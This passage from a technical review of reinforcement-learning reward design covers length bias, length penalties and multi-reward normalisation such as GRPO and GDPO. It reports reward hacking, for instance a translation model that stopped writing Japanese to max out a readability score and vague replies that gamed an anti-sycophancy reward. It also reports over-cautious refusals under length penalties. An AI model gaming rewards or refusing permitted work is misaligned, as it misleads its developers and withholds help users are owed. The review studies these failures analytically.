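The older model could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they had similar lengths. It reached 83.7% only because the correct answer was now the longer one. The four newer models show the opposite bias. AllenAI's model preferred a shorter wrong answer to a verbose correct one in 44% of cases. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes that caused some of these drops.

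Other measurements by Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models don't favour concision in general. Across the varied prompts of the benchmark RewardBench 2, their rewards still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures mix different prompts, so they may partly reflect questions whose good answers are long. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute value of the correlation averaged only 0.10 across all five models. Singhal and colleagues' reward models had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 on a similar measure, though with different prompts and policies. The strong preference for length seen in 2023 has mostly gone from these newer models, but they can still penalise a correct answer for being padded.

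Fein and colleagues also found a correction that works whether a reward model favors verbose or concise answers. They took the average difference between the model's internal states for verbose and concise answers, then removed that direction from the state before scoring. AllenAI's accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on concise answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a percentage point.

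### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers are sometimes better. In one example from Singhal and colleagues, a multiple-choice question asks which mixture a magnet can separate. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave a short wrong answer, paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and added a long explanation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the ideal correlation between reward and length may not be zero, because people often favour detailed answers and some users ask for them.

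Length-controlled evaluation is meant to measure whether answers have improved apart from their length. The researchers above did this by grouping answers by length, comparing policies with similar average lengths, or plotting score against length. The benchmark AlpacaEval reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts GPT-4's verdicts for its bias toward longer answers. In Zhao and colleagues' DPO test with Qwen, this adjustment lowered the ordinary reward model's win rate from 61.7% to 58.6%. Bias Fitting still scored higher, at 62.2%.

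These methods can show that a policy writes better answers at a given length, but not what the right length is, because a word count doesn't distinguish useful detail, such as the safety warning in the drain-cleaner example, from padding. Comparing answers of equal length also gives a policy no credit for recognising that a question needs a longer answer.

Fein and colleagues' maths test avoids some of this difficulty by keeping correctness fixed while the length changes. It requires answers that someone can check, and Fein and colleagues note that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing. For advice about a blocked drain, a developer would have to read the extra sentences and judge whether the user needs them.

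## What is lost when answers are made shorter?

A length penalty removes padding, but it also removes any other text that adds less reward than the penalty subtracts. In the drain-cleaner example, that text was a safety warning. In a factual answer it could be an expression of doubt, and in a reasoning model it could be the step where the model checks its result.

A developer can easily miss such losses, because a model can pass many tests without the omitted content. Each answer on a multiple-choice exam is a single letter, so a model can keep its score while its written answers get worse.

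### Shorter, surer and more often wrong

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a controlled test of a length penalty. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with about 3 billion parameters, on general prompts. The total reward was

R = reward-model score − λ · tokens / 100

The score came from a recent Skywork reward model, which stayed fixed. The researchers set the strength λ to 0, 4 or 8. At each setting, they trained four models with different random seeds for 600 steps each.

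A λ of 8 penalizes length heavily. A ten-token remark, such as a note that sources disagree, lowers an answer's score by 0.8 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.8 points means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 69% of the time. The remark therefore offsets this penalty only if the reward model predicts that raters would choose the answer that includes it at least that often.

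The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which need a written answer, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The models also gave a probability that each of their TriviaQA answers was right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
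| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answer gets higher confidence than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

To get the calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The last row shows how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

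At λ = 8, answers were 17% shorter than at λ = 0, and TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, barely changed, so a developer who tested only with multiple-choice questions would have missed the drop.

Reinforcement learning can itself change a model's accuracy and confidence, so the runs with no penalty are needed to separate its effect from the penalty's. In those runs, neither accuracy nor confidence changed much, so the losses at λ = 8 come from the penalty.

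Overconfidence, measured as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that increase and higher confidence for the other 4.

The size of the loss is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% at λ = 0. At λ = 4 the interval runs from 47% to 57%, which includes the starting value of 56%, so the experiment doesn't establish a loss of accuracy at the weaker setting.

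The researchers suggest that the length penalty removes hedging. Reward models tend to give lower scores to correct answers that express doubt, and expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty strengthens an existing bias toward sounding sure. They call such a shift from one bias to another "reward bias substitution". They did not measure whether the reward came to depend more on confidence during training. The explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because removing hedges does not make a correct answer wrong.

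In GRPO, a strong length penalty weakens the influence of the rest of the reward, including the reward model's score. That would not by itself push TriviaQA accuracy below 56%, where it stood after training on that score alone. The penalised models may also have declined to answer more often, which would count as wrong. The researchers thought this unlikely but did not measure refusals. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

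### How reasoning can collapse

A reasoning model has more to lose, because it uses the text before its answer to work the answer out. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems with several different rewards. The simplest reward with a length penalty was

r = c − 0.3 · tokens / 8,192

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 8,192 is the maximum length in training. A correct answer always scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one never scores above 0, so the penalty looks too weak to outweigh correctness. It still ruined the model.

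| Reward | Training step | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 | 30.0% |
| Correctness only | 1,000 | 88.8% | 4,091 | 33.3% |
| Length penalty on all answers | 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 | 30.0% |
| Length penalty on all answers | 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 | 0% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AIME is a harder competition with 30 problems a year. Training for correctness alone shortened the MATH-500 answers by 26% without reducing accuracy, so at least that much of the original length was unnecessary. At step 400, the length penalty had cut token use by 41% and accuracy by 2 points. By step 1,200, the answers had shrunk to a tenth of their original length and the model solved none of the AIME problems.

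Such a small penalty can have this effect because of how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose four responses to one problem have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. The table gives their advantages when all four are wrong and when only the longest is right.

| Tokens | Advantage if all are wrong | Advantage if only the longest is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.34 | −0.49 |
| 2,000 | +0.45 | −0.58 |
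| 3,000 | −0.45 | −0.67 |
| 4,000 | −1.34 | +1.73 |

When one response is right, correctness outweighs length, and training strongly reinforces the long correct answer. When all four are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides these small differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also tiny, so the shortest wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.34. Cutting the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.003 would leave these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the differences.

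When every response in a group is wrong, training favors shorter answers, so the policy learns to stop reasoning sooner on problems it can't yet solve. Lee and colleagues used groups of 16 responses. All 16 are wrong in 2.8% of groups if the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, and in 72% of groups if it solves the problem 2% of the time. Shorter reasoning lowers accuracy on hard problems, which makes all-wrong groups more common and shortens answers further. The length term in Kimi k1.5 has the same weakness.

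Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages bounded, so Lee and colleagues are wrong when they go further and claim that the advantages grow without limit as the responses become similar in length. In a group of two wrong responses with different lengths, the advantages are always +1 and −1. The problem is that they stay this large even when the lengths differ by only a few tokens.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

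One fix is to apply the length term only to correct answers. Then, when every answer in a group is wrong, all of them get the same reward and their advantages are zero, so training no longer shortens reasoning on problems the policy fails to solve.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, used a reward of this kind:

r = 1 + α / √tokens for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

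At α = 4, a correct answer of 400 tokens scores 1.20 and one of 10,000 tokens scores 1.04. Halving the length of the first adds 0.08 to its score, while halving the second adds less than 0.02. Since hard problems usually need longer answers, the scoring encourages brevity mainly on easy ones.

The bonus also keeps every correct answer at least 1 point above every wrong one. Many other penalties subtract from the reward for a correct answer, and if the penalty is strong, a long correct answer can get a reward close to zero, hardly more than a wrong answer gets. Ling and colleagues argue that accuracy collapses when such a penalty pushes answers below the length the model needs.

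They first tried GRPO and found that answers shortened very quickly, because dividing by the standard deviation magnified the length bonus whenever all the answers were correct. They switched to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and averaged three runs for each setting. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model:

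| α | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6% | 1,629 | 92.4% | 4,141 | 54.7% | 12,816 |
| 4 | 90.1% | 218 | 91.3% | 1,906 | 55.7% | 9,058 |
| 8 | 91.9% | 139 | 88.5% | 1,362 | 50.7% | 9,618 |
| 10 | 87.6% | 133 | 78.9% | 816 | 42.3% | 7,242 |

At α = 4, the method removes more than half of the tokens on MATH-500 and lowers accuracy by about 1 point. At α = 10, accuracy on MATH-500 is 13.5 points below where it started, even though every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one.

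The policy loses accuracy because training maximises the average reward, which can be higher for shorter answers even when fewer of them are correct. Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time when it uses 400 tokens and 80% of the time when it uses 100. At α = 1, the average rewards are 1.00 for the longer answers and 0.88 for the shorter ones. At α = 10, they are 1.43 and 1.60. Training starts to favour the shorter answers when α exceeds about 4.6. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers removes the reward for short wrong answers, but training can still trade accuracy for brevity.

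At α = 10, accuracy fell by 5 points on GSM8K and by more than 12 points on each of the harder tests, which were not part of the training. The policy learned to give short answers on problems where this reduced accuracy only slightly, and it then did the same on problems that needed more work. A developer who tested only on problems like those in training would have underestimated the loss.

Correct-only rewards also cause a problem with GRPO. If all the responses in a group are right, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO again scales these differences up to full size. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 responses right in 44% of groups. Lee and colleagues tried a correct-only reward with two random seeds. One run reached step 1,200 with 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500 and 59% fewer tokens. The other collapsed to 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens. Even the better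 run solved only 3 of the 30 AIME problems, down from 9.

Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length term on wrong answers causes collapse, however small its weight. They tried three weights, the smallest a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers, and all three runs collapsed. But their printed formula for these runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what they describe. One of their two runs without such a term also collapsed. The penalty on all answers gives clearer evidence because its formula matches their explanation.

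### Penalties that adapt

If the right amount of pressure depends on the problem and changes during training, a fixed penalty will often be wrong. Lee and colleagues designed ACOER, an adaptive version of the correct-only reward. It compares the length of a correct answer with a budget, set at 85% of the recent average for correct answers. The weight on brevity starts low, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% at a time when accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps.

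The model trained with ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500, almost the same as before training, while using 62% fewer tokens. On the easiest of the benchmark's five levels, it used 79% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On the hardest level, it used 53% fewer and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Small gains on easier levels nearly cancelled this loss in the average. Lee and colleagues report only one run of ACOER, so they can't rule out that it sometimes collapses, as their fixed correct-only reward did with one seed.

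*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) adapts the penalty to each response instead. It charges only for the text that follows the first correct answer:

penalty = tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens

The penalty is meant to remove repeated checking of a result that is already right. It applies only to correct responses. If a 2,000-token response first reaches the right answer at token 1,500, it loses 0.25 of its reward. A response that begins with a wrong answer and later corrects itself is not penalized for the correction. On one competition problem, the original Qwen3-8B model checked its correct answer seven times. After training, one version gave the answer without further checks.

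Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on short examples. For one version, they used the shortest of several correct responses to each problem, and for the other, they removed the summary between the reasoning and the final answer. They tested both on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense, coding and long documents, and compared them with other ways of limiting length.

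| Qwen3-8B trained with | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 69.9% | 8,298 | 68.5% |
| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 68.6% | 6,337 | 61.9% |
| Adaptive penalty, shortest examples | 69.0% | 6,349 | 63.9% |
| Gradual penalty from 8,000 tokens | 67.6% | 5,954 | 58.9% |
| Adaptive penalty, no summaries | 68.7% | 5,925 | 62.4% |
| Penalty relative to the group, as in Kimi k1.5 | 64.8% | 4,583 | 50.2% |

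The version without summaries made responses about 28% shorter and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives the drop as 1.6. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the same method cut token use by 40% and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points.

Losses on some benchmarks are larger than these small averages. The version that cut 28% of the tokens lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 by 6.1 points, but it did not lower the score on MATH-500, where the original model already scored 93.6%. Answers on benchmarks with short, easy questions can be shortened a lot with little loss of accuracy, so these benchmarks bring the average loss down.

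The adaptive penalty is also only modestly more accurate than simpler methods when response lengths match. The cut-off at 8,000 tokens and the first adaptive version both average about 6,340 tokens, and the adaptive version is 0.4 points more accurate. At about 5,940 tokens, the other adaptive version is 1.1 points more accurate than the gradual penalty. The Kimi-style penalty loses far more accuracy, but it also shortens responses far more, so its result doesn't show how it would perform at a milder setting.

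Accuracy falls even though the penalty applies only to correct answers, because the policy can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Training therefore favors checking only if checking gains more reward on average by correcting wrong answers than it loses by lengthening right ones. Suppose checking takes up a quarter of a response and corrects half of the wrong first answers. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, checking loses 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 points of reward on average and gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Training will then discourage checking, although checking would raise accuracy from 80% to 90%.

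With these numbers, checking increases the expected reward only when the first answer is right less than two-thirds of the time. The penalty therefore suits a policy whose confidence is low when its answer is doubtful. An overconfident policy will skip the most useful checks. In the Llama experiment, the length penalty made the model overconfident, though that experiment used a chat model and a different kind of penalty.

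### Answers that shrink without a length penalty

Answers can also become too short when no reward term is about length. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist sycophancy, using GRPO and a reward with five terms. The terms rewarded answers that stayed the same under social pressure, followed the evidence in the prompt, took the position the evidence supported, avoided empty agreement and were factually correct.

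Without a minimum length, the average response fell below 60 tokens by step 400, and the policy produced noncommittal replies. The KL divergence from the reference policy reached 0.74.

The reward term for resistance to pressure suggests how this can happen. It is 1 minus the probability, as estimated by a separate model, that the response contradicts the answer given without pressure. A reply such as "There are several factors to consider" contradicts almost nothing, so it can score as well as a careful argument. Other terms should have offset this, since one penalised hedging and another required a clear position on some prompts. But the short replies evidently scored well enough overall for training to reinforce them.

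Under the covariance rule, replies get shorter even without a length penalty if shorter replies tend to earn above-average rewards. Once all the replies to a prompt are similarly vague, they may earn equal rewards. Their GRPO advantages are then zero, which leaves little to move the policy back towards fuller answers.

Mohsin and colleagues solved this by first fine-tuning the model on answers written without social pressure and then raising the KL coefficient to 0.2, rather than by setting a minimum length. In the final version, the trained Llama 3.1 model's responses averaged about 271 tokens. They don't report a run with only a minimum length added, so it is unclear whether that would have been enough. A policy can also satisfy a minimum by padding a vague reply.

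### Does brevity make answers less safe?

A length penalty could lead a model to refuse more often and warn less often, because a refusal takes only a sentence while a warning adds length to a helpful answer. A test that counts refusals of harmful requests would show the increase in refusals as an improvement but would not detect the loss of warnings.

Some evidence suggests that models trained with a length penalty refuse too often. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and a similar length penalty. Late in training, a GPT-4 judge preferred the models' answers less and less often, and Miao and colleagues identified over-cautious refusals as the remaining fault. They showed examples but did not compare the refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty, so the penalty may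 not have caused them.

Rewarding shorter answers may also encourage models to tell people what they want to hear. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. Explaining to someone why they were wrong probably takes more words than agreeing with them. If a reward model scored both kinds of answer equally, a length penalty would favour the endorsement.

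That is a correlation in existing answers, and the training experiment didn't find a matching effect. When a user questioned a correct answer, the Llama model switched to a wrong one in 58% of cases at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, and the differences weren't significant. The starting model already switched 65% of the time, which left less room for an increase. Abandoning a correct fact under questioning is also different from endorsing bad behaviour, so a result about one doesn't establish how a length penalty affects the other.

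Shorter reasoning could make a reasoning model either safer or less safe. A model may need longer reasoning to recognise that an innocent-looking request is part of a harmful plan. But it may also use that reasoning to work out how to comply, in which case shortening it would make the answer less dangerous. Lee and colleagues, Ling and colleagues and *Correct, Concise and Complete* tested reasoning penalties on problem-solving rather than harmful requests, so their results don't help to decide between these possibilities.

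Evidence on this question also depends on how developers shortened the reasoning. Setting a lower reasoning effort or stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens leaves the policy unchanged, so any effect on safety comes from the limit itself. A length penalty in training changes the policy, which may then reason less even when it has plenty of room. A model trained by Ling and colleagues, for example, wrote a separate thinking section for only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K questions, but for all 30 AIME problems. It had learned to skip this step on easy questions. The model might also skip the step on a harmful request that looks easy, and testing the original model at low effort would not reveal that.

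To separate the two effects, a developer could train one policy with a length penalty and one without, then test both at several reasoning limits. The tests would have to measure over-refusal as well as responses to harmful requests. If the two policies differed at the same limit, the length penalty would be responsible. If each became more or less safe as the limit changed, the amount of reasoning would itself affect safety.

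Pressure to be brief can also make a model's reasoning harder for overseers to read. *Correct, Concise and Complete* acknowledges that its removal of summaries carries this risk.

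## Why do the weights not set the trade-off that was intended?

The influence of each score on training depends not only on its weight but also on how much it varies, how easily the policy can raise it, and how the algorithm turns the total reward into an advantage. Giving safety twice the weight of brevity therefore doesn't necessarily give it twice the influence. For example, a seemingly weak length penalty ruined Lee and colleagues' maths model because of how GRPO computes advantages.

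### Rewards that hardly vary

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt with one another, so a reward term affects training only if its score differs between those responses. If eight answers to a cooking question are equally safe, the safety term adds the same amount to each answer's total reward and has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how much influence a term has when its scores do differ. They measure influence as the correlation between the term and the advantage. With weights included, the result for terms that don't correlate with each other is

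correlation = w_i σ_i / σ

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of the term's scores and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted total. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 5, safety scores have a standard deviation of 1, and both weights are 1. Helpfulness then has a correlation of 0.98 with the total, and safety has a correlation of 0.20. Doubling the weight on safety raises its correlation only to 0.37, and matching helpfulness would take a weight of 5.

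A term can also vary a lot because it is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice between 50 actions with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, although the least noisy one gave the most precise information about which action was best.

They saw a more striking failure when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, its output was a shortened version of the English sentence, and this output scored 0.99 for readability. Average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model to the original only 36% of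 the time.

The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, rescales each reward to the same spread before adding them up. The Llama model then scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred it to the original 69% of the time. But rescaling did not fix the readability reward, which still gives an English sentence a nearly perfect score for readable Japanese. A model trained for longer might still exploit that fault.

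### What GRPO loses by adding first

Adding rewards together before computing the advantage also discards information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, compare GRPO with a method that normalises each reward separately. For response j and reward terms r_k, the two advantages are

GRPO: A_j = (R_j − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), where R_j = Σ w_k r_k,j

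GDPO: A_j = Σ w_k · (r_k,j − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k)

The means and standard deviations are calculated over the group of responses to one prompt. GDPO normalises the results again across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Suppose there are two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and two responses to a prompt. The first response earns neither reward.

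| Second response earns | Total rewards | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Both rewards | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

Under GRPO, doubling the difference in total reward also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. GDPO gives a response that meets both goals twice the advantage of one that meets a single goal. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population version gives 1 and 2 in place of 0.71 and 1.41.)

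With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO cannot separate responses whose totals are equal, although Liu and colleagues also claim that it can. In their example, two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Because the totals are equal, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so they cancel and every advantage is still zero. GDPO would need unequal weights or a third reward to tell such responses apart.

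Another option is to keep GRPO but stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to call software tools correctly and in a set format. After standard GRPO training, 76% of its outputs had the right format, compared with 81% after GDPO and none after GRPO without the division. The failure may be partly due to the rewards' different ranges, which were −3 to 3 for correctness and only 0 to 1 for format. When responses differ only in format, GRPO's division magnifies that small difference, and without it the format reward has little effect.

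Normalising each reward separately has drawbacks too. If the safety scores for a harmless question all lie between 0.97 and 0.99, GDPO scales up those differences until they matter as much as large differences in helpfulness, even if they are only noise. Normalisation also cancels any weight applied to a reward beforehand, so a developer who switches from GRPO has to move the weights outside the normalisation, as in the formula above.

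### An easy reward wins at almost any weight

Even with equal spreads, training may raise one score much faster than another. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on competition maths with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, and correctness dropped at first. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but more under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

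In an experiment with DeepSeek-R1-7B, researchers lowered the weight on length to put correctness first. Reducing that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

The weight mattered so little because the gain in responses within the length limit was much larger than the loss in accuracy. With both weights at 1, GRPO raised the share of AIME responses within the limit by 83.5 points and lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. On these test problems, with the weight on correctness still at 1, that change raises the total reward whenever the weight on length is above about 0.06. The developer cared most about correctness, but losing some of it reduced the reward only slightly.

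Liu and colleagues, like Ling and colleagues, address this by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. More generally, an easy reward counts only if a harder one reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
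| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

Conditioning let more AIME responses run long and recovered the lost accuracy, fully with GDPO and partly with GRPO. AIME has only 30 problems here, so the 4.4-point gap between the two conditioned versions is little more than one problem. Conditioning also made the weights work as intended, with the share of overlong responses rising steadily as the weight on length fell from 1 to 0.25.

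Liu and colleagues go too far in claiming that conditioning completely solves the problem of the easy reward. Ling and colleagues' model still lost accuracy when the brevity bonus for correct answers was large.

### When gradients conflict

All the reward terms change the same network parameters. A term's gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, and it points in the direction that raises the term fastest. The dot product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small step along either one lowers the other term.

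Suppose a network has only two parameters, the helpfulness gradient is (3, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3. With equal weights, training moves along the sum, (2, 1), whose dot product with the safety gradient is −1, so safety falls. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, give the general condition. A small step along the weighted sum of the gradients lowers term a when

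Σ_{k≠a} w_k (g_a · g_k) < −w_a ‖g_a‖²

where g_a is the term's gradient and ‖g_a‖² is its squared length. In the example, the left side is −3 and the right side is −2 times the weight on safety, so safety stops falling once its weight exceeds 1.5. The covariance rule has the same form, with variance in place of squared length. The gradient version also allows for shared parameters, though it covers only one small step on one batch.

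Projection avoids the loss without changing the weights, by removing the part of one gradient that works against the other:

new g_h = g_h − (g_h · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) · g_s

This turns the helpfulness gradient (3, 0) into (1.5, 1.5), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. Projecting the safety gradient in the same way gives (0, 1). The sum of the two, (1.5, 2.5), raises both terms. If safety takes priority, the developer can project only the helpfulness gradient and leave the safety gradient unchanged. The step is then (0.5, 2.5), which raises safety as fast as the safety gradient would alone.

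Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, build their training method on this idea. Their rule depends on how the two gradients relate:

- If they conflict and the goals have equal standing, ORPG projects both gradients and adds the results.
- If they conflict and one goal has priority, it projects only the gradient of the other goal.
- If they don't conflict, it reduces the difference between their lengths, so that the longer one dominates less.

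The adjustment for compatible gradients is mild. It mixes the ordinary sum with a second sum, weighted at most a quarter, that replaces the ratio of the two gradients' lengths with its square root. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other and they point in fairly similar directions (a cosine of 0.6), the ratio falls from 9 to about 7.

Fang and colleagues tested ORPG on helpfulness and safety with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over three sets of prompts and three training runs, and higher scores are better.

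| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Separate gradients with projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Separate gradients with length adjustment only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Resolving conflicts contributed little to these gains. When Fang and colleagues added the gradients, they recorded no conflicts. With full ORPG, conflicts appeared only in the last third of training, in about 19% of updates. Most of the improvement in helpfulness came from the length adjustment.

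Conflicts may have been rare because the training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Prompts that ask for dangerous help would test projection more directly. Some of the gain could be over-optimisation, because the same reward models supplied both the training reward and the scores, and these runs had no KL penalty.

In mathematics, Fang and colleagues gave correctness priority over a length limit of 4,000 tokens. They cut off the same responses at three length limits, measured accuracy at each, and averaged it over five benchmarks.

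| Method | Accuracy at 2,048 tokens | Accuracy at 4,096 tokens | Accuracy at 8,192 tokens | Average length at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8% | 53.7% | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 51.1% | 60.4% | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 51.9% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 1,392 |
| ORPG | 47.0% | 59.0% | 66.7% | 2,554 |

ORPG is the most accurate when responses can be long. Its responses are shorter than the starting model's, but 63% longer than GRPO's and 83% longer than GDPO's. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, ORPG is about 4 points less accurate than GRPO and 5 less than GDPO, so a developer who needs quick answers would do better with GRPO or GDPO.

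At the longest limit, Fang and colleagues' version that adds the gradients already reaches 66.0%, so most of ORPG's lead over GRPO there does not come from its rule for combining gradients. Like ORPG, this version compares lengths only among correct responses, which is close to Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward and may explain much of the lead.

### Turning down a reward that is nearly full

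Once nearly every response meets a length limit, training has little left to gain from the length reward. But if GDPO finds one overlong response in a group, it still scales that difference up to full size. Wang and colleagues reduce the weight of a reward as its average approaches the maximum:

adjusted weight = w · (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the reward's average in the current batch, as a fraction of the range between its lowest and highest possible values. The exponent γ sets the strength of the adjustment, and γ = 0 gives GDPO. Suppose the length reward averages 0.95, correctness averages 0.40 and γ is 0.75. The factors are 0.11 for length and 0.68 for correctness, so correctness has about six times as much weight as length.

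Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens. They compared it with GDPO and with SAW, which adjusts each weight according to how much the reward varies relative to its average. The first column of figures shows the average across four maths benchmarks, including AIME.

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens |
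|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 25.6% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

The new method was 7 points more accurate than GDPO on average, and its responses were 76% longer. Its lead over SAW is about as large as the variation between training runs, and that comparison uses only two runs of one method and three of the other. Accuracy on the hardest benchmark fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, but the average doesn't show this because gains on easier problems offset it.

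A larger γ moved the trade-off further towards correctness. On problems like those in training, the average correctness reward was 0.45 with GDPO, 0.53 at γ = 0.75 and 0.54 at γ = 1, while the length reward fell from 1.00 to 0.92 and then 0.90. The developer still has to choose γ, and the best value differed between models.

Using this rule for safety would be risky. If the safety reward averages 0.99 and γ is 0.75, its weight falls to about 3% of the original, even though the remaining 1% could include the most serious failures. The weight rises again only after the average has dropped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require that training preserve a goal it has already reached.

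The formula also assumes that every reward can reach its maximum. If the best possible answers score only 0.6 on one reward, that reward keeps a high weight even when no improvement is possible. Errors in a reward can have a similar effect, because they lower its average even when the responses don't change. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for 30% of responses, regardless of their length. Correctness fell by 2.1 points with their method at γ = 0.75 and by 5.9 points with GDPO, but these were single runs.

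### Can a weighted sum reach the whole Pareto front?

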